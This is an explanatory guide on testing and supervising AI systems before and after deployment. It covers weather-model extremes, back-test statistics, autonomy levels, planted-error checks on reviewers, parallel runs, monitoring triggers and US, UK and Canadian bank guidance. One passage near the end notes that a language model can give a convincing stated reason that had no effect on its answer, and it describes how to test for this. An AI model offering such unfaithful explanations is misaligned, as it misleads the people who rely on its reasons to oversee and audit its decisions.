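Wessel and colleagues say it remains open whether AI models can forecast tropical cyclones or extreme rain beyond the historical record. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) partly tests this for cyclones, examining 178 of them, though not as record-breaking events. In 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than the IFS for about 90% of the 41 storms that could be compared. But it underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the IFS stayed closer to the reference. A coastal town deciding whether to evacuate needs to know both the storm's position and its strength.

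Rain is harder to test because the reference results are poor. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall has large regional errors. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, included daily rainfall and found that deterministic AI models, after statistical correction, were more informative about extremes in most settings. However, their main reference was ERA5, and they fitted the correction to the same data they scored. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) found that, at short lead times, the physics-based model HRRR distinguished wetter from drier cases better than a version of GraphCast did. That comparison weighted all amounts of rain equally, so it provides little evidence about record rainfall.

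### Testing a system outside its record

The first assessment had a plausible explanation, a large sample and several checks, but its warning about extrapolation did not hold for probabilistic forecasts of heat. A tester should therefore test the claim that a model will fail outside its record, just as they would test the claim that it will cope.

Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining weather models without certain extreme events to see how much their forecasts depend on similar events in the training data. A bank can do the same with a loss model by training it on data up to 2019 and testing it on March 2020. This wouldn't work with a current language model, because its training data probably includes accounts of the crash.

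The tester should also choose the scoring metric and the reference data before the test. If a second reliable reference exists, the tester should report results against both. If the systems rank differently against the two references, as happened with ERA5 and the ECMWF analysis, the tester should look for direct measurements before choosing between the systems.

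## Deciding what a passed back-test permits

After a system passes a back-test, the firm has to decide how much the system may do without a person checking each output. In practice there are three levels of permission.

| Level | What the system may do | Evidence the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for review | Propose an output, which a person approves or changes | A back-test, and a measurement of how many errors reviewers catch |
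| Act within limits | Act alone on familiar, low-value cases and pass the rest to staff | A back-test and a forward test on cases inside the limits, and software that enforces them |
| Act without case-by-case review | Act on every case, while staff check a random sample | Months of good results at the previous level, enough cases of every kind, and a tested way to switch back |

How much a passed back-test should permit depends on how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how soon someone would notice, and much less on how advanced the system is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, makes this point in a framework for its examiners. In its example, a simple rules-based program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

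### The cost of an error

Suppose checking an invoice code takes an accountant two minutes, which costs the firm £1, and the system's error rate is at most 0.6%. If a wrong code costs £50 to fix, checking saves at most 0.006 × £50 = 30p per invoice, so it isn't worth doing. If a wrong code costs £300, because the client has to amend a tax return, checking may save up to £1.80. At an error rate of 0.6%, checking breaks even when a wrong code costs about £167.

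Mistakes also add up over time, because a system tends to repeat them. If it miscodes a charge that arrives every working day, the firm will have about 20 errors to correct after a month and 250 after a year. Other errors can't be corrected, such as a payment to a fraudster who has emptied the account. The firm can have the system prepare transfers and a person release them.

In engineering, the same arithmetic often rules out letting the system act alone. If building with an undersized beam would cost £5 million and an engineer's check costs £500, the check is worth its cost unless the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low would take about 30,000 independent cases without an error. Few design firms have that many, so the system should be limited to drafting, however good its score.

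### Reviewers who miss errors

The safety of drafting for review, which looks like the safest level, depends on the reviewers. Someone who has approved 300 correct drafts in a row may not read the next one closely. According to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC warns against treating human oversight as a formality. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and time to reject an output.

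A firm can measure this by planting known errors among the drafts. If it plants 50 wrong codes and the reviewers correct 35, they catch about 70%. If the system miscodes 4% of invoices, 1.2% would still be wrong after review. A system with a 0.6% error rate would leave half as many errors without any review. The firm has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any the reviewers missed.

### Running the system beside the existing process

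Before a system acts alone, the firm should run a forward test:

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the pass rule.
2. Give the system each new case when staff receive it, with the same information, and store its answer with the time.
3. Have staff do the work as usual, without seeing the system's answers.
4. Compare the answers once the results are known. A third person, who doesn't know which answer came from the system, settles disagreements.

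A forward test prevents temporal leakage and covers problems that a tidy set of past cases may leave out, such as duplicate documents, unreadable scans and service outages.

If outcomes take a long time to arrive, the firm can start by comparing the model's decisions with its staff's. Suppose a lender runs a credit model alongside its loan officers and they agree on 92% of applicants. Switching to the model would change the decision only for the other 8%, so the lender can concentrate on those. But it still can't learn whether the applicants its officers refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them.

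A parallel run covers only the months when it takes place, so one that ends in October doesn't test year-end entries. Nobody acts on the system's answers during the run, so it can't show how customers or markets would respond to them.

### Monitoring and triggers for a new test

Once a system is acting alone, the firm can track some figures across all cases, such as the share passed to staff, the total posted to each account and the number of client complaints. It should set thresholds for these in advance and investigate any sudden jump. As the laptop example showed, the firm also needs new reference results for a random sample of cases. If staff check only the cases where the system reports low confidence, they will miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

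A random sample often misses rare, expensive errors. If staff check 150 of 900 invoices at random, each invoice has a one-in-six chance of being checked. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC suggests that monitoring may address both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. A firm can therefore add all the largest invoices to the sample, as it would in a back-test.

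Some changes require a new test even if monitoring shows no problems. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that a single validation may not be enough when model updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications change a system's behaviour. After such a change, the firm can run the old and new versions on its saved test cases and review only the answers that differ. If 12 codes out of 1,000 differ, and the new version is right on four and wrong on eight, the firm should keep the old version. Using the same saved cases for many such choices gradually turns them into tuning cases, so the firm should keep adding recent ones. A new product or type of client needs new cases because the saved ones contain no examples of it.

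A vendor may also change its model without telling anyone. The firm can ask for advance notice in the contract, and run the same 100 invoices every night to see whether the codes change. It first has to measure how many codes change from night to night even when the model hasn't changed.

The firm also needs a way to stop the system and carry on without it. National Law Review lists circuit breakers and rate limits among the safeguards in the OCC's framework. Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when something crosses a set threshold, and rate limits cap how many actions it can take in a given time. The fallback for an invoice system is usually to have staff do the coding. Coding 900 invoices a month at two minutes each takes 30 hours, and a firm that has given those hours to other work can't switch back immediately.

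### A decision from start to finish

An accountancy firm back-tests an invoice-coding system on 1,000 past invoices with checked reference codes and finds two errors. If the firm can show that fewer than 1% of the system's codes are wrong, it will let the system post them without review.

The observed error rate is 0.2%. The exact binomial method gives a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.72%, and a one-sided upper bound of 0.63%. But the invoices came from 200 suppliers, five from each. If the firm assumes a correlation of 0.2 between invoices from the same supplier, the design effect is 1.8 and the upper bound rises to about 0.9%. The system passes, but the result would not support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5%.

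The firm then compares the 1,000 invoices with those it receives now. About 6% of current invoices come from types of supplier that weren't in the test, such as customs agents and building contractors. If the system miscoded all of them, the overall error rate would exceed 6%, so staff will code these invoices. The accounting software identifies them from the supplier register, which staff maintain, so the AI system doesn't determine which invoices it codes. Invoices from suppliers not yet in the register also go to staff.

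Next, the firm looks at the two errors, a £90 train ticket coded as office supplies and a £6,200 machine coded as a repair. It decides that a mistake above £2,000 could noticeably change a small client's tax bill, so it caps the system at that amount. Of the 1,000 test invoices, 950 were under the cap, and only one of those was wrong. But reporting one error in 950 would be misleading, because the firm chose the cap after seeing the errors. It therefore counts both errors against the 950, which leaves the upper bound at about 0.9%.

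The firm now runs the system in parallel for two months. It receives 1,000 invoices a month, of which 60 come from excluded suppliers and another 40 are over the cap. That leaves 1,800 eligible invoices over the two months. If they were independent, as many as 10 errors would support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. But with nine invoices from each of 200 suppliers, the design effect is 2.6, and the limit falls to six errors.

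If a seventh error appears, the firm will stop the test, correct the system and start again with new invoices. It won't end the test early even if the error count is low, because each extra look at the results gives a poor system another chance to pass by luck.

At the end, the system and the accountants disagree on 47 invoices. The person who settles the disagreements finds that the accountants were wrong on 38, the system was wrong on five, and both codes were acceptable on four. The system therefore passes, and the firm has shown that fewer than 1% of its codes contain a mistake the accountants would have avoided. It has not shown that fewer than 1% are wrong overall, because the system and the accountants may make the same mistakes. A check of 300 randomly chosen invoices on which they agreed finds no mistakes, but by the 3/n rule up to about 1% of such invoices could still contain one.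 Adding these to the system's own errors could take the total above 1%. The firm accepts the narrower claim because the shared mistakes would occur whether or not it used the system.

The firm lets the system post codes for eligible invoices, and staff can still correct the codes before they close the month. Each month an accountant codes a random 150 of the 900 without seeing the system's answers. The system goes back to drafting if it makes three errors in one month's sample, or five in any six months. The table shows how often these rules would stop it, assuming independent errors.

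| True error rate | Three or more errors in a month | Five or more errors in six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4% | 4% |
| 1% | 19% | 95% |
| 2% | 58% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 83% | Over 99% |

The monthly rule catches a large deterioration quickly, and the six-month rule catches a smaller one. When either rule stops the system, staff recheck every code it has posted since the last month with an acceptable sample.

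The system also stops if it posts anything outside its limits, even with the right code. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports the OCC's similar view that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. It also reports the OCC's suggestion that a bank state a system's boundaries in testable terms. A limit such as "invoices up to £2,000 from listed supplier types" can be tested, unlike "routine invoices".

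The arrangement saves about 25 hours a month, which is the 30 hours of coding minus five for the sample. During the parallel run, the firm also stored the system's codes for the 200 excluded invoices. Those codes give it some evidence for deciding whether to widen the limits later.

### What bank supervisors ask

The main US guidance on testing bank models is SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC issued in April 2026 to replace SR 11-7, from 2011. It divides validation into three parts: conceptual soundness, which means examining a model's design, assumptions and data; outcomes analysis, which includes back-testing; and ongoing monitoring. Passing a back-test therefore doesn't complete a validation. If a bank urgently needs a model before anyone has validated it, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely.

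SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, said the agencies planned to request information about these systems "in the near future". In June this was still a plan, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The FDIC has separately asked for comments on its IT examinations, including how examiners can tell controlled experiments from unsafe adoption, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

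Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that examiners from the three US agencies are asking banks what limits they place on AI agents, who approves and monitors the agents' actions, whether the bank can audit the agents' decisions, and how it would shut them down. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have received a set of questions and risk tiers from their umbrella group.

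The OCC's framework, published on 4 November 2026, covers the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It calls them "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. The framework creates no new requirements, but it sets out four illustrative tiers, from low-risk tools under full human control to critical uses with some autonomy and a high impact on customers or finances. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the critical tier and AI-assisted underwriting as an example of the tier below. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC prescribes no scoring formula or fixed controls for each tier. A bank still has to choose its own error limit and sample size.

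Supervisors in the UK and Canada define models more broadly than SR 26-2, which covers methods that produce quantitative estimates. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 also covers qualitative outputs and, according to the Moody's paper *One inventory, one lifecycle*, AI components within a bank's workflows. It has applied since May 2024 to banks that use internal models to calculate capital. Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, names AI and machine-learning methods in guideline E-23's definition of a model. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 for federally supervised banks and insurers.

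### Whether results can replace an explanation

People disagree about whether good results are enough when nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers. Those who think they are can point to aspirin. Doctors could see that it worked, and gave it to patients for about seventy years before John Vane showed how in 1971. Firms also rely on experienced staff who can't fully explain their own judgements. SR 26-2 partly supports this argument. It accepts that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and that a bank may instead compare the model with others or measure which inputs affect its output.

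The main objection is that the results cover only the conditions tested. The interest forecasts in the earlier example were right 6,000 times, but anyone who could see that the system multiplied each balance by 0.0025 would have known it would fail when the rate changed.

People affected by a decision may also have a right to know the reasons for it. US lenders must tell refused applicants the specific reasons, and a low error rate doesn't supply them. According to Legal 500, the OCC's tiers depend partly on whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale that meets such duties. American Banker's *Agencies may issue information request on AI adoption, Fed official says* reports that Lael Brainard, then a Federal Reserve governor, argued that lenders need to understand how a model judges creditworthiness to be sure it complies with fair-lending law.

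Explanations need outcome tests too, because a language model can write a convincing reason that had no effect on its answer. The tester can check a stated reason by changing the input it refers to and running the case again. For example, if the model gives "high existing debt" as its reason for refusing a loan, the tester halves the debt in a copy of the application. If the model still refuses and gives the same reason, the explanation is false or incomplete.

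Good back-test results are enough to let an AI system assign invoice codes, because the cases are numerous and similar, staff can correct mistakes, and a monthly sample soon reveals a decline in accuracy. A credit model that has never been tested in a recession, or a beam design that won't be tested before people use the beam, also needs someone to examine how the system or its output works. If nobody can do that, the system should only produce drafts.
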